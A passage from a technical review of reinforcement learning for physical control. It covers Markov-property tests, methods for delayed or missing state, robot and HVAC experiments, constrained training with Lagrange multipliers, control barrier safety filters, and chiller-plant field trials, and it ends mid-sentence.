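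Shi and colleagues tried the procedure on eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The observations were blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. For histories of one to four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the Markov property holds. The search stopped at four hours with a threshold of 0.01, but would have continued with a threshold of 0.1.

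They then trained dosing policies with each history length on three patients and estimated the policies' returns from the records of the other three. The estimated return was −90.8 with one hour of history, −52.6 with four, −54.9 with eight and −59.6 with ten. Four hours was best, but only slightly better than eight. No patient followed any of these policies. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same comparison on the same six patients, so it adds little independent evidence.

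Sometimes no fixed length of history is enough to restore the Markov property. In a standard puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. After one sound from the left, the next sound has a 58% chance of coming from the left. After two in a row the chance is 64%, and after three it is 67%. Each older sound adds information, but less than the more recent ones. In simulations of this puzzle, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half the trials for nearly all history lengths up to ten, at a threshold of 0.1, though rejections became less frequent as the history grew. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's true position to the data, the Markov property held and the test rarely rejected it.

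### A score for how much history helps

The forward-backward test gives a yes or no. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score between 0 and 1. (This is a different Mysore from the one who led the drone studies.)

The first stage trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the next observation from the present observation and action. The errors that remain are the part the present couldn't explain. The second stage fits two linear models to those errors. One uses only the present observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous pairs. With $M$ for the first model and $H$ for the one with history, the score is the fraction of the squared error that history removes on later, unused data:

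$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{MSE}_M-\text{MSE}_H}{\text{MSE}_M}$$

Negative values count as zero. With plenty of data, the tank would score (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1.

Mysore evaluated the score on 16 combinations of simulated task and learning algorithm. The trained policies' recorded observations received noise of the form

$$z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the last error carries over. A larger $\alpha$ makes past readings more useful for predicting the next one, so the score should rise with it.

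The score rose in 7 of the 16 combinations, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in 1. For the Half Cheetah robot, with 17 observed variables, it rose as expected with all three algorithms. For a simple pendulum, with three variables, it fell with all three. Mysore explains that in small, regular systems the random forest learns the noise pattern itself, leaving nothing for the second stage to find. A low score can therefore mean either that the inputs are fine or that the violation is severe, and an engineer with an unfamiliar plant doesn't know which.

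Training with the noise significantly lowered the reward in 13 of the 16 combinations. On Half Cheetah, the SAC algorithm's reward fell from 8,920 to −42. But the noise also gets stronger as $\alpha$ rises, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ its variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about five, times that of $\epsilon_t$. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop in reward came from the dependence on history.

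A test on the cart and pole gave a clearer result. The score was 0 with all four variables visible and 0.42 with both velocities hidden. With the velocities hidden, an ordinary policy kept the pole up for only 43 of 500 steps, while a policy that also received the two previous observations kept it up for all 500. However, the 0.42 came from data collected by a trained policy. Data from random actions gave 0.002, so an engineer who tested only data from early exploration would have missed the problem.

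Even a correct positive result doesn't show that the missing information matters for control, since a hidden variable may not affect the best action. The surest check is to train with and without the history and compare the results, as Mysore did on the cart and pole.

### Ways to restore the missing information

Alves Neto compares methods for dealing with delay, most of which also apply to other kinds of missing state. No standard benchmark exists, so the ratings in the table are the survey's judgements based on the literature.

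| Method | What it assumes | Data efficiency | Effort to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past observations and actions | A known limit on how much history matters | Medium to low | Low |
| Recurrent network | Training can discover what to remember | Medium | Medium |
| Estimator or predictor | A good model of the plant | High if the model is good | High |
| Train across varied delays and dynamics | The variation covers the real plant | Low | Low |

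Adding history to the observation is the simplest method and suits short, fixed delays. For example, two successive positions give a velocity. Sometimes a hand-picked summary of the history is enough, such as the running total of past error that some fusion controllers receive.

A recurrent network carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, and the policy chooses its action from $h_t$. The designer doesn't have to choose a history length, and the number of inputs doesn't grow with the delay. But training has to process whole sequences in order. It also has to link a reward to something the network should have stored many steps earlier, and the learning signal can fade or become noisy over those steps.

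An estimator uses a model to infer hidden variables. In the house with an unmeasured wall temperature, it could simulate the heat flow and correct its estimate whenever the measured air temperature differed from the prediction. When readings are delayed, a predictor estimates the current state by starting from an old reading and simulating the effects of the commands issued since. Alves Neto recommends prediction for long but regular delays. Errors can accumulate, however, because each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one.

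Training across varied delays and dynamics (domain randomisation) favours a policy that does reasonably well on average, but it gives the controller no new information. Suppose half of the training tanks have no delay and half have a delay of one step. A policy that receives only the level can't use $u = -x$, which cycles forever in the delayed tanks, so it would need a gentler rule, such as $u = -0.25x$. Without delay, that rule takes seven steps to reduce the error to 13%, whereas $u = -x$ would remove it in one. A policy with memory could instead infer the delay from the tank's response to its first command. For unpredictable delays, Alves Neto therefore recommends combining varied training with memory.

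A network whose memory covers only a few seconds won't detect fouling that builds up over months. A slowly updated estimate of how much cooling each valve position delivers would be more useful for that, but the delay methods don't provide one.

### Long and irregular delays in simulation

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) compared several of these methods on simulated robots with fixed delays. The table gives the average return over a million training steps, so it reflects both learning speed and final performance. Without delay, SAC averaged 8,608 on Half Cheetah and 2,435 on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

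| Robot and delay | SAC, ignoring the delay | SAC with pending actions | SAC with step-by-step prediction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, 5 steps | −276 | 2,131 | 1,753 | 5,226 |
| Half Cheetah, 10 steps | −281 | 946 | 555 | 4,551 |
| Half Cheetah, 20 steps | −262 | 111 | 553 | 4,089 |
| Hopper, 5 steps | 89 | 2,231 | 1,537 | 2,510 |
| Hopper, 10 steps | 40 | 1,003 | 1,403 | 2,375 |
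| Hopper, 20 steps | 28 | 299 | 596 | 1,819 |

On these two robots, the list of pending actions worked better than prediction at five steps and worse at twenty. On an inverted pendulum and a two-legged walker, the list still worked better at twenty steps, so which method works better depends on the plant.

The new method relies on the fact that many different histories lead to the same present state. A tank at level 1 with a pending change of −1 and a tank at level 0 with no pending change will both be at 0 one step later, so they need the same command. If the plant is deterministic, merging such cases leaves no more states than the plant had without delay, however long the delay is. Lee, Kim and Han use this fact without searching for the equivalent cases directly. They match late readings to the actions that caused them, train a policy as though there were no delay, and use it to guide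 the policy that has to act on old readings.

An earlier method, which the new one builds on and which also simplifies the value estimates, had already achieved part of the gain. It averaged returns of 2,861 on Half Cheetah and 1,527 on Hopper with a twenty-step delay. The new method assumes a fixed delay and is exact only for deterministic plants. With random errors of 10% in the executed actions, its return fell by 16% to 35% across five robots at a ten-step delay.

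Irregular delays can also make readings arrive out of order. If the latest reading contained the full state, the controller could ignore any older one that arrived afterwards. With partial observability, the older reading may still matter. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that depends on whether the number of 1s in a series of readings is odd or even. While one reading is missing, both answers are equally likely. When it arrives, the controller can work out the answer only if it has kept track of the others.

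One controller learns a model of the plant and stores recent sensor readings with their measurement times. Whenever a late reading arrives, the controller goes back to the earliest gap and recalculates its estimate from there to the present. For each moment, it uses the actual reading if one has arrived and the model's prediction otherwise.

The benefit was largest when delays were long. In one set of tasks, a simulated arm used camera images and had 50 steps to finish. With delays of about 20 steps, the new method succeeded in 91% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, compared with 12% for a controller that treated the latest available image as current. With delays of at most five steps, the simpler controller succeeded in 99% of attempts and the new method in 90%. The new method also worked well when test delays differed from training delays.

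The new method did not always perform best. On Hopper with delays of up to 20 steps, the same learning system reached a return of 2,982 with a plain stack of received readings, compared with 1,714 with the new method. The recalculation also takes more computing time as the maximum delay grows, and Karamzade and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### A $300 walking robot with a 76-millisecond delay

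In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) studied missing state on the Mini Pupper 2, a real four-legged robot that costs $300 and uses $8 motors. When they sent the motors smooth back-and-forth commands, the joints followed after a delay of 76 milliseconds and began to track the commands poorly above three cycles per second. Motors for research robots cost $200 to $500 each and respond in under 5 milliseconds.

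The motors report their positions but not their speed or effort, for which they return values near zero. The policy trained in simulation on 60 inputs, including the position, speed and effort of all 12 joints, so the real robot couldn't supply many of those inputs.

Weddington and colleagues trained four kinds of network with PPO in a simulator that included the measured delay. They used the same rewards and settings for all four.

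| Network | How it handles the past | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | No memory | Learned to walk only with staged training |
| LSTM | Recurrent, with a separate memory cell | Learned a stable gait directly |
| GRU | Recurrent, with a simpler design | Did not converge, with or without stages |
| Transformer | Weighs up a window of past inputs | Did not converge, with or without stages |

The staged training, or curriculum, gradually increased the delay, the penalties and the size of the movements. The feedforward network could eventually follow commands in several directions, so memory made learning easier but wasn't necessary.

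The comparison doesn't include a feedforward network that receives all the pending commands. The simulated policy issued 50 commands a second, so a 76-millisecond delay covered almost four commands, but the inputs contained only the latest one. Including the earlier ones might have reduced the LSTM's advantage.

Weddington and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its memory cell, which can keep a value almost unchanged until the delay is over. They argue that a GRU can't do this, but that is doubtful, since a GRU can if it learns to keep its update gate almost closed. The Transformer result holds only for their training budget. They cite a humanoid robot on which a Transformer did about 7% better than an LSTM, after training on four large graphics processors instead of one smaller one.

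### Why the robot ignored its own joints

The LSTM policy learned a walking rhythm that continued without feedback from the joints. In simulation, its leg movements kept their size and shape when the researchers delayed the joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds. The feedforward policy's movements shrank to about a third of that size.

To find out whether the real joint readings would help, Weddington and colleagues added random noise to the joint inputs in simulation. They measured how closely the resulting gait matched the gait with perfect readings, then did the same with all the joint inputs set to zero. For both networks, noise with a standard deviation above about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) was worse than no joint feedback.

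The robot's position readings had a noise level of 0.101 radians, so they were still slightly useful. Its speed readings were much worse. The software had to calculate speed from the change in position between readings 1/25 of a second apart, which amplifies the noise. If the errors in two successive readings are independent, the expected noise in the speed is

$$0.101 \times \sqrt{2} \times 25 \approx 3.6 \text{ radians per second}$$

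Weddington and colleagues compare the measured figure of 3.17 with the 0.2 threshold and conclude that the speed signal would corrupt the policy's inputs. The comparison is loose, because the experiment added noise of the same numerical size to position, speed and effort together. A joint swinging 0.3 radians either way at the robot's 2.8 cycles per second reaches about 5 radians per second, so noise of 0.2 would matter far less for speed than for position. The speed signal was still very poor, but the experiment didn't establish a separate threshold for it.

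The robot therefore walked without real joint feedback. A small network for each joint predicted that joint's position from the policy's commands, and those predictions replaced the sensor readings. Only six of the 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured the body's rotation and tilt. The robot could respond to tipping over, but the policy received no joint readings that could show a leg had caught on something.

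The joint models learned from only 390 real samples each. Their errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.03 radians, compared with 0.1 to 1.8 for the simulator's motor model. An LSTM predicted one step ahead more accurately than a memoryless network but drifted when it was fed its own predictions, so the memoryless network worked better. Memory did help the policy, which had abundant simulated data.

On the real robot, the LSTM policy walked forwards, backwards and sideways and turned on command, though it veered slightly clockwise. It needed one main manual adjustment, while the feedforward policy needed six or more. In simulation, the LSTM policy's gait included many small corrections, but it lost some of this skill on the robot, where slower commands, a smoothing filter and the lack of joint feedback left a simpler rhythm.

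This is useful evidence that a cheap robot can walk despite a long delay and missing signals. However, it comes from only one model of robot. Weddington and colleagues report no fall rate for the real walks, and they tested hills and troughs only in simulation. The 0.2-radian threshold is specific to this robot and gait, and a task without a regular rhythm, such as inserting a plug, has no pattern to repeat when feedback is unreliable.

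### When the controller itself is slow

On the Mini Pupper, the motors and their communication link caused the delay. A large network or a planner can also cause delay by taking too long to compute.

El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025), in *RT-HCP*, measured this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from a rotating arm and has to swing up and balance. The motor needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. If a controller takes longer than that, it has to plan several commands at once and store them for the motor to use while it computes the next batch. With the computing time divided by 20 and rounded down, plus one, the minimum batch sizes were:

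| Controller | Computing time (ms) | Commands per batch | Training time to solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no planning | 16 | 1 | 53 minutes |
| RT-HCP, physics-based model | 36 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| TD-MPC, learned model | 47 | 3 | 33 minutes |
| PETS, learned model | 156 | 8 | Never solved it |

To restore the Markov property, El Asri and colleagues gave the planners extra inputs, namely the stored commands and the states that passed during the computation. PETS predicted the pendulum's motion more accurately than TD-MPC but never got it upright. Eight commands cover 160 milliseconds, during which the controller can't react to anything new. PETS also had no estimate of rewards beyond its planning horizon, so slow computation may not be the only reason it failed. Each controller had only one training run, which is too few to rank them reliably.

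In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) controlled a pair of UR5e arms with a much larger network, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model took ten control steps (about 167 milliseconds) to compute each new sequence of movements, while the arms continued with the previous one. A small learned policy steered the model by choosing the random numbers from which it generates movements.

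In the basic version, this small policy received only the observation from the start of the computation. Zhu and colleagues added the movements that the arms would make while waiting and a newer observation from partway through the computation, seven steps before the new movements began. The small policy could use this newer observation because the large model processes the images first and uses the random numbers only later.

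The three test tasks were inserting a power connector, putting a shoe in a narrow bag and positioning a bag with both arms. The original model succeeded about 40% of the time. With both additions, the success rate reached nearly 100% after 100 to 125 practice attempts. Without them, the same learning method struggled to reach 80% in as many attempts on the connector and bag-positioning tasks, and took almost twice as long on the shoe task.

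Adding only the list of movements worked about as well on two of the tasks but did not reach a high success rate on bag positioning. Knowing the pending commands is enough if the controller can predict their effects, but it needs a newer observation to detect anything that moves unexpectedly during the wait.

This is stronger hardware evidence for adding state than the quadruped study provides, because the robot, the large model and the learning method stayed the same while the inputs changed. The success rates are averages over the last ten attempts, so a system reported at "nearly 100%" could still fail several percent of the time. The newer observation also requires a model that processes images separately from generating movements. Zhu and colleagues note that the technique they used to join movement sequences smoothly can slow the arms' reactions, because it keeps them following parts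 of the old plan.

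## Can safety limits be enforced outside the reward?

A controller with a complete state can still break a safety limit if doing so raises the return. Under the roundabout reward, for example, the reward for a fifth of a second of driving offset the penalty for a collision. Engineers can state the limit separately from the reward. One approach is to require the learner to keep violations below a set amount during training. Another is to add a safety filter, which checks every action and corrects or replaces unsafe ones before they reach the plant.

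### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal to the ordinary MDP. This is a cost $c_t$ that measures how far the plant is outside a limit at each step. Training then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the total violation that the engineers will tolerate. With $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the two expected sums, a standard method combines them into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

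$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, because $\lambda d$ is a constant. The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty weight, but training adjusts it as well as the policy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

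Here $\hat J_c$ is the current estimate of the expected violation, $\eta$ is a step size, and clip keeps the result between 0 and a cap.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 units of discomfort, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1. If the estimated discomfort is 8, $\lambda$ rises to 1.3, which increases the penalty for discomfort. If a later policy reduces discomfort to 3, $\lambda$ falls by 0.2. The designer chooses how much discomfort to tolerate, and training finds the penalty weight. The designer must also choose the step size and the cap, and both can affect the result.

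### Why a limit on an average allows dangerous steps

A CMDP limits an expected total, so good runs can offset a bad one. Suppose a chemical reactor may exceed its maximum temperature by an average of 1 degree-minute per batch. If 99 batches never exceed it and one runs 10 degrees too hot for ten minutes, the average is 1 degree-minute, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though the one bad batch could damage the reactor. Discounting weakens the limit further, because later violations count for less.

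*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls this statistical safety. Hard safety means satisfying the limit at every step, and according to the survey, process plants typically need it both during and after training. Some designs in the survey limit the probability of a violation instead of its average size, and tighten the limit by a margin to allow for uncertainty. But small probabilities accumulate, so if each step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

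A tolerance of zero seems to solve the problem, provided some policy can achieve it, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero.

### Comfort as a cost or as a constraint

Liebeskind and colleagues tried a tolerance of zero in the simulated Brussels house where they also tested twelve fixed comfort weights. The house has no cooling, and a run can start outside the comfort limits, so no policy could avoid every violation.

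They trained two actor-critic algorithms, SAC and DDPG, first with fixed weights and then with a Lagrange multiplier capped at 100. For MPC, they used the same fixed weights, then a penalty of 1,000, which was large enough to act as a constraint. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods and, for SAC and DDPG, over five training runs. One degree-hour means one degree outside the limits for one hour.

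| Controller | Treatment of comfort | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing PI controller | – | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | Constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Constraint (Lagrangian) | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Constraint (Lagrangian) | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC | Weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
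| DDPG | Weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

At the largest of the twelve weights, 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Treating comfort as a constraint raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does.

Most of that difference comes from using a larger weight. Since the violations never reached zero, the multiplier could only rise, and it ended at its cap of 100 in all ten runs. This cap is fifty times the largest of the twelve weights, and a different cap would have changed the energy use. The choice of algorithm also mattered more at these high weights. The Lagrangian learners used at least 20% more energy than the constrained MPC and still left more discomfort. DDPG did better with a fixed weight of 100 than with the multiplier,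 cutting discomfort by more than half while using 2.5% more energy.

The last improvements in comfort took far more energy than the earlier ones. For the whole house, avoiding one degree-hour took between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh at weights from 0.05 to 0.4. Replacing a weight of 2 with the constraint took about 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG.

These results come from a simulation of one house with perfect forecasts. The MPC also had more information than the learners. It estimated the hidden temperatures of the building's mass and received forecasts of the heat from occupants, while the learners had no past temperature readings. Missing state may therefore explain part of the learners' disadvantage.

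### When a penalty works as well as a constraint

The shadow price is how much the objective worsens when a violation is reduced by one more unit. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation and its weight exceeds the shadow price, the penalty and the constraint have the same best solution. For example, if removing the last degree-hour of violation takes 13 kWh, a controller with a penalty weight of 10 kWh per degree-hour will leave it, while one with a weight of 20 kWh will remove it.

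Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared penalties with hard constraints using model predictive control (MPC) in simulated commercial buildings. Their score weights comfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each, and lower is better. On 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight did 0.2% better than a hard constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A weight about a third as large did only 7.5% worse than the constraint on the training scenarios, but its score was almost five times as high on the new buildings.

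A constraint can also be too strict. Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with the weight on comfort cut to a hundredth of its usual value. One of the penalties then beat the constraint by 28%, because it had left some discomfort in place that was not worth removing at the lower weight.

### A barrier rule, step by step

A safety filter works on individual actions, so it doesn't rely on averages. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a level $x$ that must not exceed 10, a natural choice is $h(x) = 10 - x$. The filter then requires

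$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\beta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use. After $k$ steps, at least $(1-\beta)^k$ of the original margin remains. As *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves in one line, a margin that starts positive can therefore never become negative.

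For example, a tank with $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$ has an upper limit of 10 and a current level of 9.5, and $\beta = 0.5$. The margin is 0.5, and at least 0.25 must remain, so the next level can be at most 9.75. If the policy outputs $u = 2$, which would raise the level to 11.5, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action, 0.25. An output of 0.1 would pass unchanged. If the policy keeps outputting 2, the level rises to 9.75, 9.875 and 9.94, and approaches 10 without crossing it.

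The guarantee holds only if the filter's model is right. Suppose a leaking inlet adds 0.1 per step, which the model omits. If the policy keeps selecting actions that add water, the level settles at 10.2, where the filter forces a correction of −0.1 that balances the leak. Setting the filter's limit at 9.8 would keep the level at 10, but a larger leak would still push it above 10, and without a leak the margin would waste capacity.

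### A filter that acts too late

With the one-step pipe delay from the earlier tank example, the level follows $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t-1)$. If the level is 9.5 and the previous command was 1, the next level will be 10.5 whatever the filter does now.

A filter that receives only the level calculates a margin of 0.5 and permits a further increase of 0.25, which takes the level to 10.75 a step later. A filter that also receives the pending command can apply the rule to the predicted level of 10.5. The margin at that level is −0.5, and the rule requires the next margin to be at least −0.25, so the new command must be −0.25 or lower. This starts to bring the level back down, but it can't prevent the violation at 10.5.

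To prevent it, the filter would have had to use the predicted level one step earlier and cut the command from 1 to 0.25. The filter therefore needs the full state, as the policy does. It also needs to start from a safe state, and *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a safe current level is not enough, because the filter cannot change commands already committed. Alves Neto recommends combining a safety filter with inputs that account for the delay.

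Prediction is harder when something in the environment moves independently of the controller, such as a car ahead that may brake. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) notes that earlier methods for plants with delays did not cover this case.

Even without delay, there may be no safe action for a filter to choose. For example, a cold building can't always reach its comfort range within one five-minute step. In that situation, Chen and colleagues' filter for learned policies left the policy's action unchanged, while their MPC minimised the violation first and then the cost. The designer has to choose such a fallback in advance.

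### The hotel controller's fixed layers

The filters in the hotel valve controller don't predict the room temperature. They limit how the valve moves and when the learned policy may control it, and training can't change any of them. The first is a rate clamp:

$$\bar a_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar a_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar a_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\ 0,\ 100\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the valve position (in percent) the policy proposes, and $\bar a_{t-1}$ is the last position any controller commanded. If the valve is at 40% and the policy proposes 90%, the clamp limits the command to 50%. A holding rule then keeps the valve in place for three five-minute cycles and ignores changes of less than 2%.

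Another layer decides whether the policy stays in shadow mode or becomes active. It can promote the policy after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, or an operator can promote it. The layer automatically demotes the policy if the measured rate reaches 60%. Separate software sends commands to the building only for units with "live" status. Ali and colleagues also keep a rule-based controller as a fallback.

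These layers protect the valve from rapid movement better than they protect the guests from discomfort. A policy could shut the valve in steps of 10 points without breaking the clamp or the holding rule. Only demotion would respond to the hot room, and the 60% threshold lets a lot of discomfort build up first. The threshold may need to be loose, because the policy reduced comfort violations only from 57.4% to 42.3% in a simulated comparison for one unit. In shadow mode, the clamp has had little effect.

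### Limits built into other designs

Engineers can also restrict the actions a policy can choose. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) used a fixed layer in an occupied house to reject any thermostat setting below 17 °C, whether it came from the learned controller or MPC. The learned controller also began by imitating existing data, so it didn't start with random actions. A minimum setting is simple to check, but it keeps the house warm only if the thermostat and heating equipment work.

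*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) applied a similar idea to a simulated reactor that makes polymers. The policy chooses 14 settings per batch, including how fast to increase the feed, the target temperatures and the constants of the temperature controller. Ordinary PI controllers then run the reactor.

They trained policies for three objectives and tested the best policy for each on 50 batches. None broke a limit, and on average the batches finished more than an hour sooner than with a manual recipe. They also trained 288 policies that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 of those completed all 50 batches, and the one with the fewest violations was outside the limits in 1.54% of states.

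This is good evidence for keeping the structure that process engineers already use, but it isn't a guarantee. Both kinds of policy were trained with penalties for violations, and 50 batches without a violation are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of almost 6% of batches.

Another option is to check the policy mathematically after training. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, tried to certify that a policy would keep eight simulated zones between 20 and 26 °C. Their proof starts from recorded states where the next temperatures were safe. It then bounds how much the next temperatures could differ if the building started from a nearby state instead.

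The bound came to 0.997 °C. This is less than half the width of the comfort range, 3 °C, so they report a safety margin of 2.003 °C. The certificate has several weaknesses:

- It applies to a policy retrained with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. The policy behind the paper's main comfort result had at least one zone outside the range in 15.4% of steps.
- The proof requires the recorded temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25 °C, but the paper supports this condition by showing that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C.
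- The bound uses the strongest reactions found in the data, and the building's true reactions could be stronger.
- The calculation measures how close recorded states are to each other, which doesn't prove that every possible state is close to one of them.

### Learning from commands that never ran

A filter can also make training harder. In the tank without delay, proposals of 0.25, 2 and 5 all become 0.25. All three give the same next level and reward, so training does not favor the safe proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A policy that had learned to propose 5 would raise the level to 14.5 if the filter failed.

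If return estimates are the same across a wide range of proposals, the policy gets no information about which way to change. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can stop learning altogether.

One remedy is to credit the result to the action the plant received. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimates on executed actions, and the hotel controller records them for its nightly training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) also trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those that worked better than expected.

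Another remedy subtracts a penalty for the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is zero for a proposal of 0.25, about 3.1 for 2 and about 22.6 for 5, so it gives the learner a direction in which to adjust its proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including experiments on real quadrotors, in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none.

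They also compared treating the filter as part of the plant with building it into the policy, so that training can calculate how the filter changes each action. In theory, the best possible return is the same for both approaches. In their experiments, action aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this approach could match or beat the other.

Chen and colleagues compared a filter with two kinds of penalty for training PPO policies for commercial buildings. The filter replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that a thermal model predicted would keep the zone comfortable. The table shows the losses per step, in thousandths. The first two columns are averages of three runs, and the rest are averages of two.

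| Treatment | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 400,000 steps | Total loss, 1.2 million steps | Total loss, 3 million steps | Part due to discomfort, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 49.9 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrangian | 93.2 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Filter | 61.4 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The filter kept discomfort very low from the start. But after about 1.3 million steps, the filtered policies began to use more energy and cause more emissions while staying within the same comfort limits. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause, but they suggest that PPO may have credited the policy's proposed actions with the results of the filter's corrected ones.

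The fixed penalty failed for a different reason. Its weight was about four times the shadow price, so the best policy under that reward would have kept the rooms comfortable, but training did not find that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that sharing one reward among all the zones made it hard to learn which zone had caused a violation.

On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the policies trained for 1.2 million steps had losses of 0.0354 with the Lagrangian, 0.0499 with the filter and 0.0585 with the fixed penalty. MPC with a hard constraint had a loss of 0.0119, about a third of the best learned policy's, although it planned only one step ahead.

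## What have trials on real equipment shown?

Most results so far come from simulation. The main exceptions are tests on drones, a walking robot and robot arms. Engineers have also tried learned controllers on a few larger plants, where a trial can last for months or a mistake can end an expensive experiment.

### Two chiller plants

A chiller plant supplies the cold water that flows through a large building's cooling coils. Chillers take heat out of the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane put a learned controller in charge of two such plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

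Trane's existing controller was a set of rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing its target temperatures, flows and pressures. The learned controller made these choices instead, every five minutes. It received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the number of cooling towers to run and the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. The reward at each step was the negative of the energy the plant used.

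At each site, the two controllers alternated daily for three months, so both faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. In one trial, for which the paper gives details, it kept within its limits about as consistently as the rule-based controller did.

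Some of the saving came from balancing the power used by the cooling towers against the power used by the chillers. Running the towers harder uses more power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The learned controller adjusted the target temperature for this water to the conditions, whereas Trane's rules kept it fixed.

This is good evidence of a real saving. Alternating days is much more reliable than comparing one season with the next, and the learned controller was compared with rules that Trane had already tuned. But heat stored in a building can last longer than two hours, so one controller's day may have slightly affected the next day's results. The trials also took place between the cool and hot seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran near its maximum and the controller had fewer choices, so the saving over a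 full year might differ.

At one site, the saving grew during the trial. Over the same period, the controller gained more data, the team fixed faults in its software, and the weather cooled as autumn began. The trial can't show how much each contributed.

### Screening 100,000 actions

The team did not train a policy network. It trained ten neural networks to predict what would happen after each possible action. Each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach. At every step, the software then did the following:

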